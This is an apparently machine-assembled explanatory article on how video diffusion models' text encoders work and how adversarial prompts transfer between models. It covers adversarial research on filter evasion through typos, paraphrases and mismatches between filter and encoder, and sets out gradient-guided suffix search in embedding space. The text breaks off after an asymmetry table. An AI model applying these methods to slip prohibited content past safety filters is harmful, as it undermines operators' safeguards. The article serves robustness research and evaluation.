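# Text encoders in video diffusion models and the transfer of adversarial prompts

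## What does the text encoder do, and what is an attack through it?

A text-to-video diffusion model uses neural networks to turn a written description, the prompt, into a short video clip. *T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025), a study of how small changes to a prompt damage the clip, divides such a model into three parts. The text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The generator, a diffusion network, starts from random noise and turns it into a compressed video, guided by those vectors. The decoder expands the compressed video into frames.

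The generator receives information about a prompt's wording only through the encoder, so the encoder is a natural place to attack. An adversarial prompt has been deliberately altered to make the model produce output that a plain reading of the prompt, or the operator's rules, would not allow. People write some of these prompts by hand and find others, called optimized prompts, by automated search against a score. Many video models use the same few encoders, taken from earlier work on language and images, so a prompt that exploits a quirk of one encoder might work on several video models. Researchers have tested this idea much more on image models than on video models.

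### One prompt, from words to frames

Given a prompt such as "a panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris", one of Li and colleagues' test prompts, a text encoder's tokenizer first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 49,408 entries for CLIP, an encoder trained to match captions with images, and 32,000 for T5, a text-only language model. A common word like "coffee" usually stays whole, while a rare string is split into pieces.

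The encoder then computes a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embedding of "drinking" depends on the surrounding tokens as well as the word itself. Wan, an open video model from Alibaba, uses umT5, a multilingual version of T5, which outputs a sequence of 512 vectors, according to the technical report *Wan* (2025). The panda sentence needs only a small part of that length.

The generator then makes the video. As *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains, engineers train a network by adding noise to real data in small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse each step. To make a new video, it starts with pure noise and applies the learned reversal repeatedly, typically about 50 times in Wan. Wan works on a compressed grid in which one video token stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels over (mostly) four frames. By the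 formula in the report, an 81-frame clip at 1280 by 720 has 75,600 video tokens, all guided by at most a few hundred text vectors.

The prompt steers the video through attention layers, usually cross-attention. A cross-attention layer computes a query vector from each video token, and a key and a value vector from each text token. Comparing queries with keys gives a map of how strongly each part of the picture relates to each word. *LLM-grounded Diffusion* (2023) explains this briefly for image models. Each video token then receives a mixture of the text values, weighted by that map, so a patch that is turning into fur can draw mostly on "panda", and a patch of background on "cafe". ModelScope, an early open video model, used cross-attention in the layers that handle the space within frames, with the prompt embedding as key and value (*ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report* (2023)).

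Some newer models have no separate cross-attention. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) contrasts Wan2.1 with CogVideoX, another open video model, which joins text and video tokens into one sequence and lets them all attend to each other. With cross-attention, the text vectors stay fixed from one block of the generator to the next, as *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) points out for image models. In a joint sequence they change from block to block, which matters for attacks because the generator goes on processing the text after the encoder has finished. CogVideoX and LTX-Video both take their embeddings from T5-XXL, a very large T5, but LTX-Video uses cross-attention because its developers found that it worked better (*LTX-Video* (2025)).

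One more operation amplifies the prompt at each step. Both Wan and CogVideoX use classifier-free guidance, in which the generator makes one prediction with the prompt embedding $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\emptyset$, then exaggerates the difference:

$$v_{\text{cfg}} = v(x_t, t, \emptyset) + s\,\big(v(x_t, t, c) - v(x_t, t, \emptyset)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly noisy video at time $t$, $v$ is the direction in which the generator would move it, and $s$ is the guidance strength. Stable Diffusion, an image model, has a default $s$ of 7.5. At that setting, each step multiplies any change that an altered prompt makes in the prompted prediction by 7.5. After the last step, the decoder turns the grid into pixels without using the text.

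### Why the encoder is usually frozen and borrowed

"Frozen" means that the encoder's weights do not change while the generator trains. Developers can also train the two together, as they did for GLIDE, an early image model. The teams behind Imagen and Imagen Video then recommended using a ready-made encoder, and most developers followed, as the LTX-Video report recounts.

Developers leave the text encoder untrained partly to save memory and computation. Wan's encoder alone takes up more than 20 GB of GPU memory, and training it would require more, while the generator already accounts for over 85% of the computation. The Wan team trained only the generator. Another reason is that an encoder's original training exposes it to far more language than video captions contain. *Enhancing Motion in Text-to-Video Generation with Decomposed Encoding and Conditioning* (2024), for instance, keeps the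 original encoder expressly to preserve the model's ability to generalize.

Freezing does not always give the best pictures, though. *Efficient Scaling* showed that further training of the encoder improved every cross-attention image model in the comparison, and that a weaker encoder with such training roughly matched a stronger frozen one. If video developers did the same, their copies of T5 or CLIP, which stay identical while frozen, would diverge, and an attack tuned to one copy would probably work less well on the others.

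The encoder is a possible common weak point because the same prompt, cut to the same length and prepared in the same way, gives the same embedding in every generator that uses the same encoder weights. Anyone can study an openly published encoder without running a video model. This saves a lot of time, since HunyuanVideo, a large open model, can take up to 50 minutes to generate a single clip at its highest quality.

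Transfer is possible but not guaranteed, because each generator learns its own mapping from embeddings to video, and the same embedding need not lead to the same failure. A second encoder may also interfere. *SafeGuider* (2025), a study of image models, notes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1 contain the same CLIP encoder, but Flux.1 pairs it with T5-XXL. The most direct reason for caution about video comes from Li and colleagues, who adapted an image-model attack that pushes a prompt's embedding away from its starting point and ran it on ModelScope. The size of the push had almost no relation to the damage in the video, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.08. This is one attack on one old video model, and random characters may be a poor way to push an embedding. Still, the result rules out the assumption that displacing an embedding is enough to ruin the video.

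### The filter is a second reader

Public services usually place a safety filter before the generator, after it, or both. A prompt filter is normally a separate network. *InGuard* (Zeyu Wang, Xiaodan Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of image models, explains that operators tend to choose compact encoders such as BERT and mE5 because they need a fast answer. These encoders are unrelated to the generator's own encoder. For video, *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tested Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

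The filter and the generator's text encoder process the same sentence with different vocabularies and different training, so their results may not match. Suppose an operator banned pandas. The filter might miss "pnada" even though the generator's encoder gives the fragments an embedding close enough to produce the animal. It might also block "a Fiat Panda parked in Paris", from which the generator would have made a car.

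The InGuard paper compares two prompt classifiers on 10,000 test prompts. One, built on a multilingual BERT, assigned the correct grade of sexual content 89.15% of the time. The other, a small classifier on top of the text encoder in the image model FLUX.2-klein, reached 93.76%. The two must have given different grades to at least 4.6% of the prompts, or about 460 (calculated from the published accuracies). The BERT classifier wrongly flagged 13.08% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.94% for the other. FLUX.2-klein's encoder is much larger than BERT, which may explain much of the gap. Even a filter that matched the encoder perfectly would not show what the generator does with the embedding.

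A filter on the finished video avoids the problem of wording, but each check requires generating the full video first. Some services add prompt rewriting, in which a language model rewords the user's text before the encoder processes it, so a third component interprets the prompt. Li and colleagues credit HunyuanVideo's rewriting step with neutralizing the words they had inserted into prompts.

### Three edits to the panda

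Research on attacks against language systems groups edits by whether they change characters, words or sentences. The panda sentence shows why this distinction matters for encoders.

Scrambling some characters turns the prompt into "a pnada drniking coffee in a cafe in Paris", which people can still read easily. A tokenizer without an entry for "pnada" breaks it into fragments, and since vocabularies differ, CLIP and T5 may receive quite different fragments from the same typo. Of the three edits, scrambling should therefore have the effect that depends most on the encoder. It is also the easiest to undo, because a spell-checker can correct many of the typos before the prompt reaches the model.

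A word-level edit replaces a word with another real word or inserts one. When Li and colleagues changed "drinking" to "drink" in the same sentence, the panda disappeared from CogVideoX's clip. In another prompt, they put the word "diffuser" before a description of a cyclist racing through a city, and CogVideoX left out the cyclist and the bicycle. All of these words are in the dictionary, so a spell-checker would not correct them. Character-level and word-level edits together make up the token-level attacks.

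A paraphrase attack keeps the meaning of a prompt but replaces most of the words, as in "at a Parisian coffee house, a black-and-white bear from China's bamboo forests sips from its cup". A good text encoder should place this sentence near the original, which also helps ordinary users, who phrase the same request in many ways. But a filter that looks for the word "panda" will miss the paraphrase, and the video will still show a panda. The same ability may let an encoder recognize the panda from a typo and from a description. If so, a better encoder would handle typos better but also make paraphrase attacks easier. This hypothesis is plausible but needs evidence from models with different encoders.

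### A wrong video and a forbidden video

Researchers use the word "attack" for two quite different aims. Li and colleagues want the video to go wrong. They write $X$ for the original prompt, $X'$ for the altered one and $G$ for the video model, and look for

$$\max_{X'} \; f(G(X)) - f(G(X')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(X, X') \ge \epsilon$$

where $f$ scores the video, either for its match with the original prompt or for its amount of motion, and $g$ measures how similar the two prompts are. The text has to stay nearly the same while the video changes. A missing panda counts, and so does a panda that never moves.

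Someone who wants forbidden content has the reverse problem, because the text has to change enough to pass the filter while the video keeps the forbidden meaning. An attack of the first type can succeed in many ways, since almost any wrong video will do. The second type needs a video with a specific meaning and usually has to get past one or more filters. A model is fragile if changing a verb ending removes the panda from its video, but that is little evidence of how easily someone could get banned material out of it.

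Optimized strings may even suit the first aim better. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) uses plain descriptions as its unsafe test prompts, on the grounds that optimized strings push a video generator towards abstract texture in which a person would not recognize any harm. This is a stated reason for a design choice, which is weaker evidence than a measured comparison. If it holds generally, an optimized string can ruin a video and trigger an automatic detector without producing what the attacker wanted.

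### Transfer, and what a success rate counts

A prompt transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was optimized for. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally for language models. An attacker builds prompts on a system $L_0$ and tries them on a target $L$; the attack is direct if the two are the same and a transfer attack if they differ. For video models, $L_0$ can be the text encoder alone. Whether the target contains that same encoder then makes a large difference, because if it does, only the generator is new, whereas with a different encoder the embedding changes too.

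The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's criterion for success, which varies widely between studies. Li and colleagues mostly report the average drop in a video score, which is not a rate, while other studies count clips that a judge (a person or another model) labels harmful. These figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things.

Even when studies judge success by the same criterion, the way they count tries can outweigh other differences between them. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. This probability is 98% when $p$ is 1% and $K$ is 392, the number of tries in one of the studies that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. They also ran unaltered harmful prompts on a Llama 2 chat model, sampled at a high randomness setting, and got a success rate of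 0.83 when one success in 50 tries was enough. An earlier study had reported 0.31 for one try per prompt on the same model, though with a slightly different judge. Video generators start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different clip each time, and repeated generation can inflate the success rate in the same way.

Judges also make errors, and their error rates can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case where attacks truly succeed on half of the prompts against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The judge would measure 0.60 if it caught 90% of the real successes on one system but also counted 30% of the failures as successes. It would measure 0.46 if it caught 76% of the successes on the other system and wrongly counted 16% of the failures. This matters for comparing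 encoders because scrambled strings tend to produce odd outputs, which automatic judges are prone to misjudge. A token-level attack could therefore look stronger than a paraphrase attack because of judge errors alone.

A transfer rate also needs a baseline, because some of what looks like transfer may be the new model's response to the plain content of the prompt. In the InGuard experiments, prompts optimized against old Stable Diffusion checkpoints got prohibited images out of newer image models, but ordinary descriptions with no optimization did so more often on four of the five models. To separate transfer from the effect of the content, a study has to run the unaltered request on the same target, with the same judge and the same number of tries.

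## Which video models use which text encoder?

Developers describe their choice of text encoder in their technical reports, and these choices determine whether a prompt optimized on one video model passes through the same encoder on another. Early video models used CLIP's text encoder, later ones mostly used T5, and since late 2024 a growing number have used large language models, usually ones that also process images. *GRAN-TED* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to choose and adapt encoders, describes the same progression for image and video models together. The table covers video models with published weights.

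| Encoder type | Video model | Developer | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ModelScope | Alibaba | CLIP |
| T5 | CogVideoX | Zhipu AI | T5-XXL |
| T5 | LTX-Video | Lightricks | T5-XXL |
| T5 | Open-Sora | HPC-AI Tech | T5 |
| T5 | Mochi | Genmo | T5 |
| umT5 | Wan 2.1 | Alibaba | umT5 |
| Language model and CLIP | HunyuanVideo | Tencent | a multimodal language model; CLIP-Large |
| Language model and CLIP | Step-Video-T2V | StepFun | Step-LLM; Hunyuan-CLIP |
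| Language model and CLIP | Kandinsky 6.0 Video (2026) | Kandinsky Lab | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct; CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| Language model | EasyAnimate | Alibaba Cloud | Qwen2-VL-7B |
| Language model | HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Tencent | Qwen2.5-VL; Glyph-ByT5 for lettering |
| Language model | LTX-2 (2026) | Lightricks | Gemma 3 12B |
| Language model | MiniMax H3 (2026) | MiniMax | Qwen3-VL-32B |

The list leaves out some models, including LTX-2.5 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3. A model's name is a poor guide to its encoder because developers sometimes change encoders between versions. Lightricks moved from T5-XXL to Google's Gemma 3 between LTX-Video and LTX-2, and Tencent changed encoders between HunyuanVideo and HunyuanVideo 1.5. A prompt that depends on a quirk of T5-XXL may well stop working when a user upgrades from LTX-Video to LTX-2.

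Several of the best-known services are missing because their developers have not published the encoder. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), the report on an open model, lists Google's Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6 as closed systems without available source code. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) also lists Kuaishou's Kling 2.5 as closed. Alibaba published the encoder of the earlier Wan 2.1, umT5, but Wan 2.6 may not use it. Members of the Kling team worked on GRAN-TED, but a research paper does not reveal which encoder the commercial product runs. If an optimized prompt works on one of these services, an outsider cannot tell whether a shared encoder is the reason.

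### CLIP

CLIP's training pulls a caption's embedding towards that of its own image and pushes it away from those of other images. This ties the embeddings closely to what things look like, but does little to make the encoder track grammar or word order when a rough match is enough to pick out the right image. *EasyAnimate* (Xu, Huang et al., 2024) criticizes both CLIP and T5 for missing fine details and misunderstanding complicated relations between objects.

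CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, including a start marker and an end marker. Software usually cuts off the rest, so words near the end of a long prompt may have no influence through CLIP. An attacker who adds text to the front of a long prompt can push part of the original description past the limit. The effect of this truncation would look like a quirk of the embedding.

In OpenAI's original CLIP, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the end marker's vector therefore reflects the whole prompt, and training compares that vector with the image. A word inserted at the start of the panda sentence can change every vector after it, but a word added at the end does not change the vector for "panda". Not every encoder called CLIP works this way. According to the *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), that model's Hunyuan-CLIP encoder attends in both directions,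 though it keeps the 77-token limit.

### T5 and umT5

T5 was trained only on text, by filling in missing stretches of sentences, so the generator has to learn the whole connection between words and pictures from its own captioned images and videos. T5's encoder attends in both directions, so the vector for "panda" can depend on "drinking", "coffee" and "Paris", and an edit anywhere in the sentence can shift every other vector. This may be how changing "drinking" to "drink" removed the panda from CogVideoX's clip, but the generator also mixes text and video tokens, so it could equally be responsible.

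T5 does not have CLIP's fixed limit of 77 tokens, so each development team chooses its own, such as 512 tokens in Wan. A longer limit gives users room for detailed descriptions and gives an automated search for adversarial prompts more positions to change. However, the same edit can matter less in a long prompt, because other words repeat or imply what the edited word conveyed.

umT5 has T5's basic design but a vocabulary several times larger, to cover its many languages. The *Wan* report gives its handling of both Chinese and English as one reason for choosing it. Multilingual reading widens the gap between the generator and a filter: a panda request in Chinese can produce a panda, while a filter with only English training may not recognize the word. Because of the larger vocabulary, a typo that works against T5 need not have the same effect on umT5.

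### Language models as encoders

The language models in the table were trained mainly to predict the next token of a text, and most were then trained further on images paired with questions or instructions. They can process long prompts, but their tokens generally cannot attend to later ones, because a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to it. This is a drawback for a generator because, in the panda sentence, the vector for "panda" cannot reflect the coffee or the cafe, which come later. Several teams therefore add a small network, trained with the generator, in which tokens can attend in both directions.

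Each of a language model's dozens of layers produces its own vector for every token, so developers also have to choose which layers the generator will use. Xu and colleagues use the second-to-last layer of Qwen2-VL, Alibaba's image-and-text model. They found that the text vectors were often much longer than the video vectors, which made training unstable, so they rescale the text vectors and pass them through one more trained layer. The rescaling removes most differences in length, so an edit to the prompt should have little effect on the video unless it changes a vector's direction.

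H3, a model from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, encodes text using the hidden states of the 50th layer of Qwen3-VL-32B, according to its model card. vLLM's instructions for running the model, *MiniMax H3*, also describe a layer-50 encoder. The encoder processes reference images as well as text, so a user can influence the encoder's output without writing any text.

Others combine many layers. Li and colleagues describe, in the GRAN-TED study, a method that normalizes the vectors from all $N$ layers and averages them:

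$$c_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{LayerNorm}(h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the output of layer $i$ and $c_{\text{text}}$ is what the generator receives. The change in $c_{\text{text}}$ after an edit is the average of the changes in the normalized layers. If an edit disturbs only one layer out of 36, the average divides the disturbance by 36. A search that optimizes a prompt against the last layer alone would then be targeting a quantity that has little effect on the video. The study's own encoder uses learned weights instead of a plain average. These weights are frozen after an initial period of training so that the text signal does not keep changing as the generator trains.

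LTX-2 goes furthest in processing the language model's output. HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026) keep Gemma 3 frozen and use the outputs of all its layers, because they think early layers hold something close to the sound of words and later ones hold more complex meaning. A matrix, trained briefly with the generator and then frozen, compresses these outputs into one vector per token. Another network, the connector, lets each token attend to those before and after it. It also fills the unused positions at the end of the prompt with learned "thinking tokens", which can collect information about the whole sentence. The video and audio halves of the generator have separate connectors.

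If HaCohen and colleagues are right about the early layers, LTX-2's generator receives more information about spelling than a generator that uses only a late layer. The design alone doesn't show whether this would help it recognize "pnada" or pass the scrambling on to the video. Knowing that the encoder is Gemma 3 is also not enough to calculate the vectors that steer LTX-2, because the matrix and the connectors are part of LTX-2, not Gemma 3.

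Step-Video-T2V pairs Hunyuan-CLIP with Step-LLM, StepFun's own language model. Each token in Step-LLM attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the model has no length limit. The generator receives the vectors from both encoders as one sequence through cross-attention. Both encoders read the first 77 tokens of a prompt, but only Step-LLM reads the rest, so an edit near the end of a 200-token prompt can affect the video only through Step-LLM.

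HunyuanVideo 1.5 has two text encoders. Qwen2.5-VL encodes the description of the scene, and Glyph-ByT5 improves the accuracy of written words in the video, such as those on a shop sign. ByT5 models process text as individual bytes, so a word with a letter or two out of place is still nearly the same input.

### HunyuanVideo's two readings of one prompt

The original HunyuanVideo passes the prompt to the generator by two separate routes. Tencent's team chose a multimodal language model as the main encoder. *HunyuanVideo* (2024) argues that this model's training on images aligns its vectors with visual content better than T5's, and that it is better than CLIP at detailed description and reasoning. The team also chose it because it can follow a system instruction, a fixed text that the software places before the user's prompt to direct attention to the important information.

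Each token attends to everything before it, so the vector for "panda" depends on the instruction as well as the user's words. Running the same language model without the instruction gives different vectors from the ones that steer HunyuanVideo, even with the same weights. An optimized prompt could lose some of its effect for this reason alone.

The language model's output then goes through a bidirectional token refiner, a small network that lets earlier tokens use information from later ones. The vector for "panda" can then reflect the coffee and the cafe mentioned later in the prompt. Only the refined vectors enter the generator. Its first 20 blocks use separate weights for text and video tokens, and the next 40 process both as a single sequence.

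On the other route, CLIP-Large processes the same prompt, and the model keeps only the vector of the last non-padding token (padding is filler that brings short prompts up to a standard length). As in the CLIP described above, that vector summarizes the whole prompt, or its first part if the prompt exceeds CLIP's limit. The model enlarges the vector and adds it to the timestep embedding, which represents how much noise remains in the video and is fed to every block. The summary therefore influences every block without the word-by-word matching of attention.

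A successful edit may have to act on both routes, because a prompt optimized on CLIP alone controls only one summary vector, and the language model would still encode the sentence token by token. Suppose a nonsense string gives a CLIP vector close to that of "panda" but has no meaningful encoding in the language model. The generator would receive a weak overall hint of a panda and no detailed description of one. The hint's effect depends on the generator's learned weights, so another model with the same two-route design could respond quite differently.

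Tencent configured HunyuanVideo with several multimodal language models "for different purposes", so two versions may have different main text encoders. Tencent also rewrites prompts, which makes it harder to attribute any resistance to attacks to the encoders themselves.

### Wan's comparison of encoders

Alibaba's Wan team compared umT5 with two language models as text encoders and found that umT5 performed best, contrary to the trend toward language models. The team trained the small, 1.3-billion-parameter version of its generator to make still images with each of three encoders that handle both Chinese and English: umT5 (5.3 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (a text-only Qwen model) and GLM-4-9B (from Zhipu AI). It kept the other settings unchanged and took the language models' vectors from the second-to-last layer. Training with umT5 gave the lowest loss, meaning that the generator's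 predictions were closest to the training data. umT5 still performed best when the team added a bidirectional refiner to the two language models, as Tencent had done.

They also compared umT5 with a vision-language model, Qwen-VL-7B, this time using Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). umT5 scored 43.01. Qwen-VL scored 42.91 with vectors from its second-to-last layer and 43.72 with vectors from its last layer. That difference of 0.81 is about eight times the gap between umT5 and the better Qwen-VL setting. The team judged the two encoders comparable and preferred umT5 because it is smaller.

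The comparison measured output quality on still images with a small generator. It did not include misspelled prompts, inserted words or paraphrases, so it does not show whether umT5 resists attacks better or worse than a language model. A generator with lower training loss on clean captions could even be more sensitive to unusual wording, if it learns to rely on exact phrasing.

GRAN-TED reached a different conclusion about encoder quality than the Wan team. Li and colleagues tested encoders on 6,641 captions, each paired with one true statement and several false ones that differ from it in small ways, such as a swapped attribute. An encoder passes an item if its embedding of the caption is closer to that of the true statement than to those of the false ones. Multimodal language models did markedly better than other types, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct did best. Li and colleagues used newer models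 than the Wan team and trained a small network on top of each encoder to combine its vectors. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

Even a perfect score on that test would be weak evidence that an encoder handles typos well. It scores well by separating "a panda drinking coffee" from "a panda spilling coffee", which look alike but mean different things. To handle typos, it must instead place "pnada" near "panda", even though the two strings are tokenized differently. Training the small network is more relevant to paraphrase, because it pulls together differently worded captions of the same image. But that network exists for the test and is not part of a video generator.

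### Which models share the same weights

For a transfer experiment, two generators count as sharing an encoder only if the encoder weights are identical. Using different encoders from the same family is a much weaker link. Based on their published descriptions, the video models fall into the following groups.

| Encoder weights | Video generators | How sure the match is |
|---|---|---|
| umT5 | Wan 2.1 with 1.3 and 14 billion parameters | firm: one developer, one encoder |
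| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Kandinsky 6.0 Video Lite and Pro | firm |
| Qwen3-VL, layer 50 | the two generators inside MiniMax H3 | firm |
| Qwen2.5-VL | HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Kandinsky 6.0 Video | likely, if Tencent uses the same size and version |
| T5-XXL | CogVideoX and LTX-Video | likely, but T5-XXL exists in more than one version |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | HunyuanVideo and Kandinsky 6.0 Video | likely, but both also have a language model |

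Models confirmed to share an encoder make the cleanest experiments. H3 is especially convenient because vLLM's instructions describe two 66.3 GB generators that handle different tasks but share one encoder on one server. Wan's two sizes also share an encoder, as do Kandinsky's. If a prompt works on the small version and fails on the large one, the encoder's weights can't be the cause of the difference. But sibling models also share training data and design, so success on both would not prove that the encoder was responsible. CogVideoX and LTX-Video are a more demanding test because they come from different companies and feed the text into the generator in different ways.

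Stable Diffusion 1.4, Flux.1 and HunyuanVideo all use CLIP ViT-L/14, though HunyuanVideo takes only one summary vector from it. A large share of the earlier research on optimized prompts for image models therefore concerns weights that HunyuanVideo also uses. ModelScope, the only model in the first table that relies on CLIP alone, uses the larger ViT-H/14, which was trained separately. A prompt optimized for Stable Diffusion 1.4 would have to transfer between encoders to work on ModelScope.

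Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL use almost the same tokenizer, so a typo should break into nearly the same fragments in EasyAnimate, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and MiniMax H3. The weights that turn those fragments into vectors are different. T5 and umT5 differ more, because their vocabularies are also different.

Even when two video models use identical encoder weights, their developers may place different instructions before the prompt, use different layers or cut the prompt off at different lengths. Any trained refiner or connector also changes the encoder's vectors before the model uses them to generate video. Video models that use T5 have fewer such differences, because their developers generally take the encoder's final output and put no instruction before the prompt. All else being equal, an adversarial prompt should be more likely to transfer between models that share a T5 encoder than between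 models that share a language model.

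## How does a search in an encoder's embedding space find a prompt?

A search for an optimized prompt requires comparing wordings, and doing this by generating and inspecting the output for each one is slow. According to *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023), one early attack on image models needed 10,000 generations per prompt. At HunyuanVideo's slowest speed, generating 10,000 clips would take 347 days.

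The search program changes some of the prompt's tokens, runs only the text encoder, and scores the new embedding by how close it is to embeddings it should approach or avoid. It keeps the changes that improve the score and repeats. To save computation, the generator runs only at the end, to check whether the prompt works.

The search works only if an embedding's position predicts what the generator will produce. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from Stable Diffusion with its CLIP encoders, so the results below are for image generation unless stated otherwise.

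### Scoring a swap

Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, studied harmless swaps of one thing for another. The original prompt might be "A swan swimming in a lake" and the target "A horse swimming in a lake". The search leaves the original words alone and adds a few tokens after them, called a suffix, until the picture shows a horse. Its score for a candidate prompt $x$ is

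$$S(x) = \cos\big(H(x_{\text{target}}), H(x)\big) - \cos\big(H(x_{\text{original}}), H(x)\big)$$

$H(x)$ is the encoder's output for the whole prompt, with all the token vectors joined into one long vector. Cosine similarity, $\cos$, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A high score therefore means the candidate's embedding is close to the target sentence's and far from the original's.

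Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the original prompt at (1, 0) and the target at (0, 1). The score is the similarity to the target minus the similarity to the original, so the original scores 0 − 1 = −1 and the target scores 1 − 0 = 1. An altered prompt at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is 60% of the way from −1 to 1, even though its text still begins with a swan.

Real embeddings are much longer. Shahgir and colleagues pad every prompt to CLIP's limit of 77 tokens so that prompts of different lengths are comparable. At 768 numbers per token, a typical size for CLIP, $H(x)$ has 59,136 numbers. A suffix added to a CLIP prompt can change only its own positions and the padding after them, which in a short prompt are most of the 77. The generator still receives the original embeddings for the swan, and the suffix has to outweigh them. This may be why some attempts to turn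 a backpack in a forest into a cabin produced images showing both, which Shahgir and colleagues did not count as successes.

### Choosing the next token

Checking every five-token suffix is impossible because CLIP's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ of them. A search that changes one token at a time still has about 247,000 options at each step.

Gradients cut this down. The trick comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, a study of attacks on programs that sort text into categories. A computer can represent a token as a "one-hot" list, with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. A real prompt never contains half of one token and half of another, but the encoder's arithmetic works just as well on fractions. One can therefore calculate how the score would respond if a little of the 1 moved from "lake" to "pond". A single run of the encoder forwards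 and a single pass backwards give this slope for every entry in the vocabulary. For replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$, the estimated change in the score is

$$\Delta S \approx \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

where $x_i^{(b)}$ is the entry for token $b$ in the list at position $i$. The estimate can be badly off, because a slope describes tiny changes and swapping a whole token is a large one.

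In the two-number example, the slope of the score at the original, (1, 0), is 0 along the first axis and 1 along the second. One possible swap would move the embedding by (−0.4, 0.8), to (0.6, 0.8). The gain predicted from the slope is 0.8, and the true gain is 1.2. Another swap would move it by (0.5, 0.9), to (1.5, 0.9). Its predicted gain is higher, at 0.9, but the new score is −0.34, so the true gain is only 0.66. Because ranking swaps by gradient can put them in the wrong order, these searches use the gradient only to make a shortlist. They then run the encoder on prompts built from that list and keep the one with the best actual score.

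Being free to use any token helps the search a good deal. When Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped words in film reviews to fool a classifier, they required each new word to preserve the meaning, and found only 41 working examples, 2% of the reviews the classifier had got right. A suffix search has no such requirement, and its results usually read like a list of unrelated words.

An ordinary use of this kind of search is to reconstruct a sentence from its embedding. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) retrained CLIP's text encoder so that small typos changed its embeddings less. They then recovered more of the original sentence than they could with the standard encoder. An encoder trained to be less sensitive to typos might be easier to search, though their reconstruction test did not involve adversarial prompts.

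### Changing several tokens at once

Shahgir and colleagues started from a method that other researchers had developed for attacking language models. It replaces one token per step because the effect of a word in a language model depends heavily on its neighbours, so two swaps that each look good separately may do badly together.

If an encoder treats a sentence more like an unordered collection of words, the effects of separate swaps should roughly add up, and a search can make several at once. Shahgir and colleagues expected this of CLIP based on *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022). That study tested whether CLIP could match an image to the correct one of two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP was right 56% of the time for spatial relations, 61% for verbs, and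 62% when the captions swapped the attributes of two objects, compared with 50% for guessing.

These tests involve CLIP's image encoder as well as its text encoder, and Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) later traced the problem to the matching between the two in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They first confirmed that CLIP is near chance (50% to 56%) at choosing between captions with swapped attributes. They then trained a linear classifier on the text embeddings alone to name the attribute of a given object in descriptions like "blue cylinder and red cube". The classifier was right 99% to 100% of the time on combinations it had not seen in training, so the text embedding does record which attribute goes with which object.

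A search over text embeddings never uses the image encoder, so the failures that Yuksekgonul and colleagues found only indirectly support changing several tokens together. The idea could still be sound, because a linear classifier can pick up information that takes up a tiny part of a vector and so hardly affects cosine similarity.

The practical gain was small. On 100 sentence pairs with ten attempts each, the search that changed several tokens succeeded 26.4% of the time, versus 24.4% for the search that changed one. If the attempts were independent, the gap would be about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues speculated that T5 encodes word order better than CLIP. If it does, the shortcut should help even less against the many video models that use T5.

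### Why a horse becomes a swan but a swan stays a swan

Shahgir and colleagues wrote the 100 pairs by hand for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The two sentences in a pair differ by one noun and should produce clearly different pictures. Each attempt produced a suffix and then five images, and it succeeded if most of the images matched the target. The researchers checked for matches with InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. Its answers agreed with the majority of three human raters on 86% of a 200-image sample. The success rate was 18.9% on a second set of 1,000 pairs, which a program made from photo captions.

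The average hides large differences between pairs and, more surprisingly, between the two directions of the same pair.

| Scene | Swap | Success | Reverse swap | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| swimming in a lake | swan to horse | 0% | horse to swan | 90% |
| swimming in an aquarium | turtle to fish | 0% | fish to turtle | 90% |
| dancing in the rain | robot to human | 0% | human to robot | 60% |
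| reading in a library | man to woman | 70% | woman to man | 50% |
| with a treasure chest | dragon to knight | 0% | knight to dragon | 0% |

Swapping the original and the target only reverses the sign of the score, so the asymmetry between the two directions must come from the search's starting sentence, the encoder, or the generator.

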